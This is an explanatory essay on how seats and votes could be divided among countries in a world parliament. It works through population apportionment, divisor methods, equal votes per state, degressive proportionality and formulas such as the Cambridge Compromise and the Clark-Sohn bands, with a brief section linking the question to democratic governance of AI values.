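# How seats and votes would be divided among countries in a world parliament

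## What a world parliament is and why its seats are hard to divide

A world parliament would be an assembly whose members represent the world's people rather than its governments. No such assembly exists. The idea goes back at least to the 1920s, when the founders of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, considered giving the League a people's assembly. The main proposal today is for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly. Democracy Without Borders, the non-governmental organisation that coordinates the campaign, wants the assembly to start as a largely consultative body and gain powers as it becomes more democratic. In the long run, voters would elect all its members directly and it would become a full parliament.

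In the UN General Assembly, each member state's government has one vote. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly proposes a separate assembly of individual delegates, with more delegates from larger countries and with opposition politicians among them. Germany's ambassador casts the country's single vote in the General Assembly, but its delegates in the new assembly would include members of rival parties, who could vote against each other. At first, each country could decide whether its voters or its national parliament chose the delegates.

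The legal scholars Andrew Strauss and Richard Falk (2024) go further, restating a case they first made years earlier for a Global Parliament that states would have no part in forming. They expect it would have to struggle for a reputation of independence and legitimacy, but think it could in time help bring states under the rule of law. Even without governments involved, someone would still have to decide how many members the voters of India and Tuvalu each elect, and whether Tuvaluans get their own member or share one with their neighbours.

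Several existing bodies resemble a world parliament in some respect. The Inter-Parliamentary Union dates from 1889, but its members are parliaments rather than people, and its work is diplomacy between them. Its *About us* page lists 183 members. Activists have met irregularly since 1982 as a "Provisional World Parliament", with unofficial delegates. The European Parliament comes closest, since it has real legislative powers and voters elect it directly, but only in the countries of the European Union.

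### Why the question comes up about AI

A few companies in a few countries now set the AI values of systems used all over the world. "AI values" here means the priorities, limits and default behaviour built into an AI system, and "AI-producing countries" means those whose companies train the most capable models, chiefly the United States and China. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the laboratories write the policies themselves and train them into their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried public deliberation about values, but neither has fully incorporated the results. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that power among governments is also concentrated. Of 40 countries in one survey, only six had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety, though this is weak evidence of exclusion because a government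 can choose not to sign. The paper makes a stronger point about standards, which rich countries write first, leaving latecomers to bear the cost of complying. Democracy Without Borders calls for a UN regime on AI with a supervisory body to provide democratic input, and makes the case in connection with a UN Parliamentary Assembly. Erman and Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, write in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI affects everyone, so its development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control. In their view, who should have a say depends on why one values democracy.

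An elected world body is only one candidate for governing AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union counts more than 60 national parliaments that have acted on AI in some way in two years, though each legislates for its own country. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a worldwide deliberation, with AI models turning the answers into a global constitution for AI. The essay concedes that a document based on a possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but replies that constitutions now accepted as legitimate began with exclusions at least as serious. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, think companies can strengthen accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI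 governance democratic.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical problem, how to build constraints into a system, and a normative problem, which constraints to build in. Most familiar training methods address the technical problem and work equally well whether experts or the public chose the values. The paper adds that an approach to the normative problem can be democratic in name only, depending on the procedure that turns people's input into a decision. In a world parliament, the rule for dividing seats and votes is a large part of that procedure.

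### Seats and votes are separate choices

Suppose the world had three countries: Alda with 6 million people, Bero with 3 million and Cima with 1 million. They set up a ten-seat assembly and divide the seats by population, so Alda gets six, Bero three and Cima one. This is **seat apportionment**, which means dividing a fixed number of seats among countries whose delegates then vote individually. If four of Alda's delegates oppose a proposal, but the other two and all the delegates from Bero and Cima support it, it passes by six votes to four.

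Now suppose the three countries set up a council instead, where each country has one vote, but Alda's counts as six, Bero's as three and Cima's as one. This is called **vote weighting**. Opinions are the same as before. Alda's representative follows the majority at home and votes against the proposal, which fails by six to four.

Alda had 60 percent of the total both times. The result changed because Alda cast a **bloc vote** in the council, putting its whole weight on one side, so the third of Alda that liked the proposal was not counted. An apportioned delegation also works as a weighted bloc vote if every delegate from the country obeys the same instruction. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly intends the assembly's delegates to vote as individuals, but accepts that those from autocratic countries may follow their governments' instructions to some degree. It suggests secret ballots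 and seating by political group as remedies.

Another choice is the **threshold**, the share of votes needed to pass a decision. If the council of Alda, Bero and Cima requires a simple majority, which means six votes of ten, Alda wins every vote by itself, and Bero can never change a result even though it has 30 percent of the weight. If the threshold is two thirds, which in practice means seven votes, Alda needs a partner. Either of the others will do, so Bero and Cima are equally useful to Alda, although Bero's vote weighs three times as much as Cima's.

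The higher threshold also makes decisions easier to block. Any four votes now form a **blocking minority**, a group with enough votes to keep a decision from reaching the threshold. Alda can block a decision alone, and Bero and Cima can block one together. So a country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its voting power, which is its chance of deciding the outcome. The gap between the two depends on the threshold and on every country's weight.

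Anyone designing a world parliament has to decide how many seats each country gets, whether a country's delegates may vote differently from one another, and what share of votes is needed to pass a decision. Some plans have two chambers with different rules for each.

### The populations

Real countries differ in population far more than Alda and Cima do. The standard source for population figures is the UN Population Division, whose latest *World Population Prospects* report is the 2024 edition. The figures below and all later calculations use that edition's projections for mid-2025. Country populations come from Worldometer, which republishes the UN data; subtracting the past year's change from its 2026 figures gives the 2025 figures. The world total comes from *Projections by countries*, a table by INED, the French national institute for demographic studies.

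| | Population, 2025 | Share of world | Multiple of Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,463.9 million | 17.8% | 154,000 |
| China | 1,416.1 million | 17.2% | 149,000 |
| United States | 347.3 million | 4.2% | 36,600 |
| Nigeria | 237.5 million | 2.9% | 25,000 |
| Germany | 84.1 million | 1.0% | 8,900 |
| Tuvalu | 9,492 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Ten largest states | 4,674 million | 56.8% | |
| Smallest 129 UN members | 719 million | 8.7% | |
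| World | 8,232 million | 100% | |

The six reference countries cover the most important cases for the comparison. India and China have the largest populations, and China and the United States both produce AI. Nigeria is large, poor and growing fast. Germany is rich and medium-sized, so its share of seats depends heavily on whether the rules favor wealth or population. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, has the smallest population of any UN member. The figure for China excludes Hong Kong and Macao, which the UN data list separately, and Taiwan.

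India and China together have 35.0 percent of the world's population. These two and eight other countries (the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh, Russia and Ethiopia) have well over half.

At the other end, the 129 smallest of the UN's 193 members, two thirds of the total, have 8.7 percent of the world's people. The largest of them is Chile, with almost 20 million people, and the group also includes the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Only 37 UN members have fewer than a million inhabitants each, and their combined population of about 12 million is close to Belgium's. The 54 states between the ten largest and the 129 smallest, from Mexico down to Kazakhstan, have about a third of humanity, but people arguing about big and small countries tend to overlook them.

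Published versions of the two-thirds figure often differ a little. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, for instance, gives around 8 percent for the 128 smallest states. Two thirds of the current 193 members is 129, rounded up. The number 128 probably dates from before South Sudan joined in 2011, when there were 192 members. On the 2025 figures the smallest 128 have 8.5 percent, so the correction is minor.

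The same source puts China's share of a population-based assembly at about 20 percent and India's at 17, but India now has more people. China is losing about 3 million people a year while Nigeria gains nearly 5 million, so any fixed table of seats will gradually become inaccurate unless the rules provide for revising it. The change over a single year is small. INED's *All countries* table puts the world total for 2026 at 8,301 million, and moving the base year to 2026 would lower the share of the ten largest states from 56.8 to 56.6 percent.

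Seats are hard to divide because countries' populations differ so widely and a workable chamber can have only so many members. The campaign puts the upper limit for efficient work between 700 and 900 members. With 800 seats, there is one seat for every 10.3 million people, and Tuvalu's share is about a thousandth of a seat. For Tuvalu to earn a full seat on population alone, the chamber would need about 867,000 members. In a chamber of 800, either Tuvalu has no member of its own, or it gets one and each Tuvaluan has about 1,100 times the representation of the average person.

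## Seats by population and one vote per state

A world parliament can allocate seats by population or give every state an equal vote, as the UN General Assembly does. Most other schemes combine these two rules, so they have the strengths and faults of both.

### Sharing 800 seats by population

The basic formula for a country's seats is its population divided by the world's, times the total number of seats. In a house of 800, with one seat for every 10.29 million people, India's exact share is 142.3 seats, China's is 137.6 and Germany's is 8.2. These shares must be converted to whole seats, but rounding the share of every country and territory in the UN data to the nearest whole number gives a total of 799, one short of the house's 800.

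A **divisor method** solves this by adjusting the number of people per seat, called the divisor, until the rounded seats add up to 800. Daniel Webster, a US senator, proposed one such method in 1832 for the House of Representatives. His method divides each country's population by the divisor and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the total is below 800, the divisor must be lowered; if it is above 800, the divisor must be raised. A divisor of 10.29 million gives 799 seats. Lowering it to 10.275 million moves Malaysia from just under 3.5 seats to just over, so it gets four seats instead of three and the total reaches 800.

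Other rounding rules would divide the seats quite differently. Thomas Jefferson's older method drops every fraction, and filling the 800 seats then takes a divisor of about 9.43 million. India gets 155 seats, China gets 150, and 96 UN members get none. The method favours large countries, because losing a fraction makes little difference to a country entitled to 150 seats but leaves one entitled to 0.9 of a seat with nothing. Webster's method does not have this bias, and the table uses it throughout.

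| | 800 seats | 800 seats, at least one per UN member | 2,000 seats | One vote per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 142 | 130 | 356 | 1 |
| China | 138 | 125 | 345 | 1 |
| United States | 34 | 31 | 85 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 23 | 21 | 58 | 1 |
| Germany | 8 | 7 | 20 | 1 |
| Tuvalu | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| India and China together | 35.0% | 31.9% | 35.1% | 1.0% |
| UN members with no seat | 69 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

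Taiwan, Hong Kong and Palestine, which the UN data list separately, together take four of the 800 seats in the first column. If the seats were divided among only the 193 UN members, India would have 143 and China 139.

A two-thirds decision in the 800-seat house takes 534 votes, so 267 votes can block one. India and China have 280 between them. *The General Assembly*, a chapter on UN reform that favours weighted voting, warns that a population measure alone could give the most populous countries a de facto veto over decisions that need two thirds. India and China do have enough votes for this, but only if they vote together and lose no more than 13 delegates. Without China, India would need every delegate from the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil to reach 267. Passing a measure is harder than blocking one, since even a simple majority takes 401 votes, and India and China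 would need 121 from other countries.

Based on the 2026 population figures in Worldometer's *Most populous countries*, India would still have about 142 seats, but China would have about 136, two fewer than a year earlier.

### The countries that round to nothing

Under Webster's method, a country needs half a divisor, or about 5.14 million people, to earn its first seat. Costa Rica is just above this threshold and Kuwait is just below it. On the 2025 figures, 69 UN members would get no seat, including Croatia, Uruguay, Qatar, Jamaica, Namibia and Estonia. The 69 countries together have about 95 million people, more than Germany, which would get eight seats.

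The simplest remedy is to guarantee every UN member one seat. If the house stays at 800, those seats must come from the larger countries, and the divisor rises to about 11.3 million. India drops to 130 seats and China to 125. Their 255 votes no longer reach the 267 needed to block, so the guarantee also removes the only veto that two countries could exercise together. Adding 69 seats to the 800 instead would also remove that veto, because blocking would then take 290 votes.

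The guarantee also has drawbacks. Kuwait, with 5 million people, and Tuvalu, with 9,492, would each have one delegate. Norway, Ireland and New Zealand, which qualified for a seat under the plain rule, would fall below the new threshold and keep their seats only because of the guarantee.

A bigger house would leave fewer countries out, and there is a theory about how big it should be. Taagepera (1972), in *The Size of National Assemblies*, observed that national assemblies tend to have about as many members as the cube root of the population, and offered an explanation based on how members spend their time. Suppose P politically active people are represented by A members. On average, each member has P/A − 1 constituents to keep in touch with. Inside the assembly, where everyone can talk to everyone, there are A(A − 1)/2 pairs of members, and each member takes part in or listens to all these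 conversations. Taagepera assumed that members are most efficient when the two loads are equal:

P/A − 1 = A(A − 1)/2

An assembly of five suits a population with 55 politically active people, with ten channels of communication on each side. For larger assemblies, the equation is approximately A³ = 2P, where A is the number of members and P is the number of politically active people. If half the population is politically active, 2P equals the total population, so A is the cube root of the total population.

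For a world of 8,232 million people, the cube root gives 2,019 members. Taagepera calculated 1,300 to 1,700 members for a world of 4 billion, depending on the number of adults and their literacy rate, which he used to measure political activity. He tested the literacy version of the model against 120 countries and dependencies. On average, assemblies were very close to the predicted size, and a typical one was within a factor of about 1.5 of it. China's assembly, with 3,040 members, was four times the predicted size.

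This evidence is decent for national assemblies but rather weak for a world parliament, because the world has almost twelve times as many people as the largest country in the data had then. Taagepera called his assumptions plausible but not self-evident. They concern how members divide their attention, so whether 2,000 people can hold a useful debate remains an open question. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly would cap membership at 900, less than half the model's figure.

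A house of 2,000 would still leave 48 UN members without a seat, including Latvia, Bahrain, Cyprus and Mauritius. India and China would keep their 35 percent and their joint veto. They would probably keep the veto even if each of the 48 got a guaranteed seat, because 48 seats are a much smaller share of 2,000 than 69 are of 800.

### Equal votes without national seats

Rounding is a problem only because countries are the units. The British journalist George Monbiot proposed a world parliament without national seats in his 2003 book *The Age of Consent*. The Irish Times' *Revolutionary ideas for global justice* describes a parliament of 600 members, each elected by a constituency of 10 million people. Fifth International's *George Monbiot*, a hostile review from the revolutionary left, gives more detail. Constituencies would straddle national borders. Campaigners would first poll random samples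 of the world's people and drop the plan if most disliked it. If most approved, a neutral electoral commission would organise the vote. Monbiot estimated that this would cost $5 billion and hoped to raise most of it through a global lottery.

The plan's 600 constituencies of 10 million people would have covered 6 billion people, nearly the whole world in 2003. Covering today's population would require either constituencies of 13.7 million or a house of 823 members. Either way, a Tuvaluan's vote would count as much as an Indian's, but Tuvalu would not be represented as a country. In a constituency of 13.7 million, Tuvaluans would be about one in 1,400 people, and a Pacific constituency would consist mostly of Papua New Guineans.

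Monbiot wanted members to have no connection with governments. If the United States threatened to cut aid to Yemen because of how a member from Yemen voted, she could answer that her decisions had nothing to do with her government. Fifth International calls this breathtakingly naive, since nation states would still exist. The objection has some force, because even a member whose constituency crosses a border lives in one country, and its government can take away her passport or imprison her. Still, the United States would have less reason to punish Yemen for votes that Yemen's government did not control.

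A second plan of this type is in the Constitution for the Federation of Earth, a draft constitution for a world government. Martin writes about it in *Constitution for the Federation of Earth* as president of one of the organisations that sponsor it. The draft's House of Peoples, one of three houses, would have 1,000 members from 1,000 districts of "substantially equal" population. Each district would have about 8.2 million people, more than the population of any of the 92 smallest UN members. Unless district populations could vary widely, people in those countries would have to share a district with neighbouring countries or with part of a larger one.

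Whoever draws the district lines can influence who wins. Under draft rules reposted on Fandom's *Dream World*, a World Boundaries and Elections Administration would define the districts and adjust them every five or ten years. The World Parliament would have to approve the maps, so sitting members would vote on the boundaries of their own seats. National parliaments that do this have often protected incumbents. In a world parliament, the vote would also decide which small nations stay whole and which are split between districts.

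Random selection avoids district boundaries and elections. The Global Assembly of 2021, a citizens' assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, had 100 members chosen by two lotteries. First, a computer picked 100 places, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near those places each recruited several candidates, and a second lottery chose among them so that the group resembled the world's population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members met online and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow.

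Such a lottery gives each person an equal chance of a seat, so national totals follow population, but only on average. Of 100 places drawn in proportion to the 2025 populations, about 18 would be in India, though 14 or 22 would not be unusual. The chance of drawing no place is 5 percent for Nigeria and 36 percent for Germany. Tuvalu would be drawn in about one of every 8,700 assemblies. A larger assembly would reduce the effect of chance for middle-sized countries, but hardly for Tuvalu.

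These gaps may be tolerable in an advisory body, whose members do not claim to speak for their countries. They matter more in a parliament with powers, because voters cannot remove a member whom nobody elected, and a government that lost a close vote could blame the draw. The people who accept an invitation may also differ from those who refuse, and matching the group on age and education corrects only part of that difference.

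### One vote per state

Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member of the General Assembly one vote and requires a simple majority on most questions. It requires two thirds of the members present and voting for recommendations on peace and security, elections to the main UN councils, the admission or expulsion of members, and the budget. If all 193 members vote, 129 can pass such a decision and 65 can block it. Members who abstain do not count as voting, so abstentions lower both numbers. With 40 abstentions, 102 votes can pass a decision and 52 can block it.

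The 65 smallest members have about 78 million people, fewer than Germany and less than 1 percent of the world's population. The 97 smallest, enough for a simple majority, have about 283 million, fewer than the United States. India, China and the United States together have 39 percent of the world's people but only three votes. These coalitions of small states are extreme cases and would probably be rare, because countries such as Qatar, Estonia, Jamaica and Tuvalu have little in common besides their size.

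The difficulty is older than the UN. Sohn (1944), in *Weighting of Votes in an International Assembly*, traced it to two principles of earlier international organisations, equal representation and unanimity. At the conferences of the International Labour Organization, the United States, with 131 million people, and Luxembourg, with 300,000, could each appoint four delegates. Under unanimity, the smallest country could block an assembly's decision by voting against it. Larger countries sometimes forced a small one to give way, but Sohn found many cases in which small countries frustrated conferences that were otherwise unanimous.

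If one vote against can stop a decision, it makes no difference whether the United States has one vote or a hundred, but the number matters a great deal once a majority can decide. The UN's founders dropped unanimity in the General Assembly but kept equal representation, and the range of country sizes has grown since then. The population gap between the United States and Luxembourg that Sohn complained of was about 440 to one.

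According to *The General Assembly*, the great powers agreed to equal votes because they saw the Assembly as mainly an adviser to the Security Council, where the real power would lie, and they may even have wanted equal votes to keep the Assembly weak. For the first decade or more, equal voting also did little harm to US interests, because the United States' allies in Europe and Latin America made up a working majority. Decolonisation then helped to raise the membership from 51 to 193. By 2018 the Assembly had passed over 18,000 resolutions, most with no tangible effect.

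The UN's Economic and Social Council also gives each member one vote, and the same chapter describes how larger countries took their economic policy business to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where they had more influence. *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) reports that the US Congress responded more directly in 1985, when it voted to cut the American contribution to the UN by a fifth unless the organisation adopted weighted voting on its budget. Large states have tolerated equal votes in a body that cannot bind them. A world parliament that starts as a consultative body could probably begin with equal votes too, but it would have trouble keeping them as its powers grew.

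### Equal persons and permanent minorities

The argument for seats by population starts from the idea that all people have equal worth. If a decision affects Indians and Tuvaluans alike, it is hard to see why one Tuvaluan's opinion should count as much as those of 154,000 Indians. O'Neill and Peleg add that a typical international decision affects a large country more than a small one because more people there have to live with it.

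Monbiot (2004), in *Monbiot's case for global democracy*, compares the UN's tiniest members to rotten boroughs, the English constituencies that kept electing members of parliament when they had hardly any voters left. He also thinks equal votes are bad for the small states themselves, because Tuvalu's vote is worth as much as India's and its government is much easier to pressure, which gives strong countries a reason to bully it. Allocating seats by population would remove that incentive, although a rich government could then try to influence individual delegates from larger countries.

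The most serious objection is that people can have equal votes and still lose every time. If the same 60 of 100 voters agree on all ten decisions, the other 40 always lose, whereas if the majority consists of different people each time, everyone wins sometimes. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, who defends democracy as a way of publicly treating people as equals, calls a group that always loses a persistent minority and argues that majority rule does not treat its members as equals. This is one of his reasons for doubting that a global parliament would be legitimate under present conditions. Another is that people in different countries have very unequal stakes in the same decision. Rising seas threaten all of Tuvalu and a small part of Germany, yet a German and a Tuvaluan would have the same vote on how to respond.

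Small nations are at obvious risk of always being outvoted. O'Neill and Peleg think that if votes were proportional to wealth and population, the larger and richer countries could impose their will on the rest. Others worry about India and China. Monbiot concedes in his book that nobody can guarantee how Indians and Chinese would vote on democracy or on environmental and labour standards, but he answers that democracy never comes with guarantees. In *The Age of Consent*, a review of the book, Tan (2004) replies that nobody can guarantee how Europeans and North Americans would vote either, and suspects Monbiot of sharing the fear he criticises.

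Under a population rule, India and China would have 35 percent of the seats, too few to outvote everyone else. The ten largest countries would have a majority, with 455 of 800 seats, but they include India and Pakistan as well as the United States, China and Russia, which do not agree consistently enough to form a permanent majority. The danger is more likely to come from lasting divisions on particular subjects, such as between low-lying islands and everyone else on climate.

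One vote per state is also a poor solution because it protects only minorities that have their own state, which leaves out groups such as the Kurds. It can also make the people of a populous country a permanent minority, since Indians are 17.8 percent of humanity but have half a percent of the votes in the General Assembly. Limits on what any majority may decide, like the rights in national constitutions, would protect both kinds of minority without giving anyone extra votes. But they would not give Tuvalu a say in ordinary decisions, which is what defenders of equal votes for states want.

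### Sovereign equality and the memory of colonial rule

Sovereign equality is the legal principle that all states have the same standing whatever their size, so none is subject to another's orders. Its defenders connect it with self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself. Tuvaluans have their own laws, language and government, but a parliament in which their fair share is a thousandth of a seat could take decisions out of their hands without considering them. *The General Assembly* adds that small countries can improve decisions, because countries of any size differ in culture, government and experience, and a minority may see things that the majority has missed.

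The reply is that legal equality does not settle how to count votes in a common institution. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have weighted votes since the 1940s, and their member states are still sovereign. Self-determination is also a right of peoples, and India's 1.46 billion people can invoke it just as Tuvalu's 9,492 can. The argument from diversity is better, but it supports hearing from every country, which one delegate each would achieve. It does not explain why Tuvalu should have as much influence on the result as India.

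A more practical argument for sovereign equality rests on consent. Amending the UN Charter takes the support of two thirds of the members, so small states can refuse to give up their votes. O'Neill and Peleg note that small states may be negligible individually but are considerable as a group, and that an international organisation needs their participation to be legitimate. This is a strong reason to expect a compromise but a weaker reason to think equal votes are fair, because large states can also refuse to take part.

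Colonial history explains some of the strength of feeling. In many colonies, white minorities kept political control through weighted voting systems known as "fancy franchises". Governments newly independent from such rule did not want to be told, at their first session in New York, that some votes should count for more than others. They saw one state, one vote as part of national liberation and as a way to take some power from the West.

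The comparison with colonial franchises is a much stronger objection to weighting by wealth than to weighting by population. Colonial franchises gave a few people many votes each, and seats by population would do the reverse. In the 800-seat house, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh, all under colonial rule within living memory, would have 235 seats. Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal would have 17 between them. But many of the 69 countries with no seat are also former colonies, in the Caribbean, the Pacific and Africa. They would be right to suspect that a new formula would leave them with nothing, unless it guaranteed each country a seat.

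### Splitting, merging and growing

One vote per state rewards countries for splitting up. When Czechoslovakia split into the Czech Republic and Slovakia in 1993, its one vote in the General Assembly became two, as *The General Assembly* points out. Two countries that merge lose one of their two votes.

The incentive to split a country for an extra vote is weak under present conditions. The General Assembly mostly passes recommendations, and Czechs and Slovaks had stronger reasons to separate than an extra vote there. A new state also needs a recommendation from the Security Council and a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly to join. If the assembly could make binding law, an extra vote would be worth more, and a government might consider dividing its territory in name only.

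Allocating seats by population mostly removes this incentive to split. The Czech Republic and Slovakia would have one seat each in the 800-seat house, and a reunited Czechoslovakia would have two. Rounding creates a few exceptions. Sweden, with 10.7 million people, has one seat, but if it split into two countries of 5.3 million, each would round up to one seat. If it split into three equal countries, none of them would get a seat.

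A population rule also creates a perverse incentive, because it rewards countries for growing faster than the rest of the world. *The General Assembly* notes this problem in its own formula, which counts population and economic output, and raises the concern that governments trying to slow population growth would lose influence. The incentive must be very weak, since one more seat takes about 10 million more people. A guaranteed seat for every UN member would bring back the reward for splitting, which is easier to obtain than the reward for growth. Any breakaway region admitted to the UN would get a delegate, however few people lived there.

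## Giving small states more seats per person

A guaranteed seat helps only countries too small to earn one by population. Other formulas favour smaller countries at every size, so that Germany has more seats per person than the United States, and the United States has more than India. This is called **degressive proportionality**. The European Union's treaties require it for the European Parliament, and several plans for a world parliament use it too.

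### The two conditions

Under a degressively proportional rule, a larger country must have at least as many seats as a smaller one, and each of its members must represent more people. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2011) state both conditions in *Mathematical aspects of degressive proportionality*, using a function A(t) for the number of seats given to a country with t inhabitants. As t rises, A(t) must never fall, and A(t)/t, the number of seats per person, must never rise.

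Degressively proportional plans lie between seats by population, which gives every country the same number of seats per person, and one vote per state, which gives every country the same number of seats. Within that range, India could have anywhere from the same number of seats as Tuvalu to 154,000 times as many, so two degressively proportional plans can treat India very differently.

Słomczyński and Życzkowski also prove that two countries can never gain seats by merging under a degressive rule. The merged country is larger than either of its parts, so it cannot have more seats per person than either of them had, and its total cannot exceed their combined total. Degressive rules therefore tend to reward countries for splitting, though less than one vote per state does.

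Rounding can make the second condition impossible to meet. The European Parliament's first definition, from 2007, applied the condition to whole seats. In *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats*, Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues (2011) showed the problem with an imaginary parliament of five countries. Greece is the largest, with 11.3 million people, followed by Belgium, Portugal, the Czech Republic and Hungary, which has 10.0 million. With 105 seats, each country gets 21. If the parliament has 106, the extra seat has to go to Greece, because no smaller country may have more seats than a larger one. But then each Greek member represents 513,869 people and each Belgian member 516,186, which breaks the condition because Belgium is smaller.

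In 2013 the EU adopted the recommendation to test the ratio of population to seats before rounding. This is also the sensible test for a world parliament, because many countries have similar populations.

### The Cambridge Compromise

The European Parliament had asked Grimmett and seven other academics for a formula to replace what it called political bartering over seats. They met in Cambridge in January 2011, and their proposal became known as the Cambridge Compromise. Every member state gets five base seats. The rest follow population, with fractions rounded up and a maximum of 96 seats for any country:

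seats = 5 + p/d, rounded up, but at most 96

Here p is the country's population and d is a divisor, adjusted as in Webster's method until the seats add up to the right total. For the 751 seats and 27 members of 2011, d was 819,000. Malta had 412,970 people, which gave it 5.5, rounded up to six seats. Sweden's 9.3 million gave it 16.4, so it got 17. Germany would have had more than 100 seats without the maximum.

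The formula meets both conditions before rounding. Five seats add far more seats per person in Malta than in France, and the maximum only lowers Germany's seats per person further.

The formula would have raised France from the 74 seats it held in 2011 to 85 and Spain from 54 to 62, while cutting Hungary from 22 to 18 and Sweden from 20 to 17. Middle-sized countries had done well in earlier bargaining, so they had the most to lose from a rule. In *The Composition of the European Parliament*, Grimmett, Pukelsheim and colleagues (2017) later offered an alternative, the Power Compromise, which raises each population to a power of about 0.93 before sharing out the seats above the base. The Power Compromise gives Germany 96 seats without a cap and stays closer to the existing distribution, but it is harder to explain to voters.

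The EU has not adopted a permanent formula. In 2023 the European Parliament stressed the need for one but considered it "not politically viable at this stage". The European Council (2023) then asked the Parliament to propose a method by the end of 2026. The Parliament's Constitutional Affairs Committee produced a draft report in January 2024, and members tabled amendments that February. Parltrack's *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* (2023), a public tracker of the file, lists no later step and shows the file as awaiting a committee decision. The European Parliament's *Votes* listing for the committee shows no vote on a seat formula in February or March 2026. Governments and the Parliament negotiated the current division of 720 seats, which gives Germany 96 and Malta six.

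This is a discouraging precedent, since the EU's members are far more alike than the UN's. But part of the difficulty is specific to Europe, because Hungary would be giving up seats it already has, and no country has seats in a world parliament yet.

### Two seats each and the rest by population

The European formula cannot simply be copied for the world, because five base seats for each of 193 countries would come to 965. Andreas Bummel, the director of Democracy Without Borders, uses the same method with a smaller base in *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018). He proposes a parliamentary assembly of at most 800 members alongside a chamber of governments. Each country gets two seats, usually one for the governing party and one for the leading opposition party. These take up 386 seats, and countries share the other 414 in proportion to population. The US Electoral College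 works in much the same way, since each state has two electors for its senators and one for each of its members of the House of Representatives.

Rounding left Bummel with 796 seats in all. He gave China 10.63 percent, India 9.25 percent and the United States 2.63 percent, or 85, 74 and 21 seats out of 800. These figures were out of date when he published them. To get 83 of the 414 population seats, China would have needed a fifth of the world's people, but *The General Assembly* puts its share in 2017 at 18.5 percent.

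The table applies his formula to the 2025 populations, using Webster's method to fill all 800 seats. Each country gets two base seats, plus about one more for every 19.4 million people.

| | Seats | Share of seats | Share of world population | People per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 77 | 9.6% | 17.8% | 19.0 million |
| China | 75 | 9.4% | 17.2% | 18.9 million |
| United States | 20 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 17.4 million |
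| Nigeria | 14 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 17.0 million |
| Germany | 6 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 14.0 million |
| Tuvalu | 2 | 0.3% | 0.0001% | 4,746 |

Compared with the published version, China loses ten seats and India gains three. The number of people per seat rises with population, as the second condition requires, though rounding causes some exceptions among other countries. For example, Togo has three seats for 9.7 million people, while Hungary has two for 9.6 million.

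India has about 4,000 times as many people per seat as Tuvalu. The differences among the larger countries are small, with 14 million people per seat in Germany and 19 million in India. Two extra seats make a huge difference to Tuvalu, a noticeable one to Germany and almost none to India.

Bummel's plan still gives India only 77 seats, compared with 130 in a house of 800 that guaranteed each country at least one. A guaranteed minimum adds seats only for countries that would otherwise fall below it, whereas base seats go to every country before population is considered. Base seats take up 48 percent of the chamber in Bummel's plan and 18 percent in the Cambridge Compromise.

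Grimmett and colleagues thought that the base should shrink as the EU grew, and one formula they discussed was 135 divided by the number of members. For 193 members, that gives 0.7 of a seat each, or one after rounding up. With one base seat per country and 607 seats divided by population, India would have about 110 seats, but Tuvalu could no longer send both a government and an opposition member.

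Bummel's distribution also changes who can block a decision. India and China have 152 seats between them, fewer than the 267 needed to stop a two-thirds vote. The 129 smallest countries have 289 seats and 8.7 percent of the world's people, so they could stop one if they all voted together. Bummel would usually require a larger majority, three quarters or four fifths of the votes. At four fifths, 161 votes are enough to block a decision, so India and China would need only nine more.

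### Population bands

An older plan, by the American lawyer Grenville Clark and the legal scholar Louis Sohn, sorts countries into groups and gives every country in a group the same number of seats. Sohn had criticised equal voting in 1944, and their book *World Peace through World Law* first appeared in 1958. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes the plan as a minimalist one for world government, designed to abolish war by amending the UN Charter. The division of seats would have mattered a great deal, because a reformed General Assembly would have taken over the main responsibility for peace from the Security Council.

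According to *The General Assembly*, the 1966 version gave China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States 30 representatives each in a chamber of 568. The next eight countries had 15 each, and further bands followed. The 12 largest countries together had 240 representatives for 2,186 million people, or one for about every 9.1 million. The other 87 independent members had 311 representatives for 891 million people, or one for about every 2.9 million.

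Clark and Sohn considered adding wealth or other measures but thought these would bring in "uncertain and invidious distinctions". Population bands were practical at a time when many countries had poor census data, because an error of a few million in China's population made no difference to its 30 seats.

*The General Assembly* updates the plan for 193 members, with population boundaries at 300, 160, 70, 40, 20, 10 and 1 million. India, China and the United States each get 5.28 percent of the votes, although India has more than four times as many people as the United States. Nigeria gets 2.64 percent and Germany 1.32 percent.

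Bands always meet the first condition, but they break the second at the boundaries between them. In the update's 2017 data, Nigeria had 2.55 percent of the population of all UN members and Russia had 1.93 percent. Nigeria had about a third more people, yet it gets twice Russia's share of the votes because the 160 million boundary falls between them. Nigerians therefore get more votes per person than Russians, the reverse of what degressive proportionality requires.

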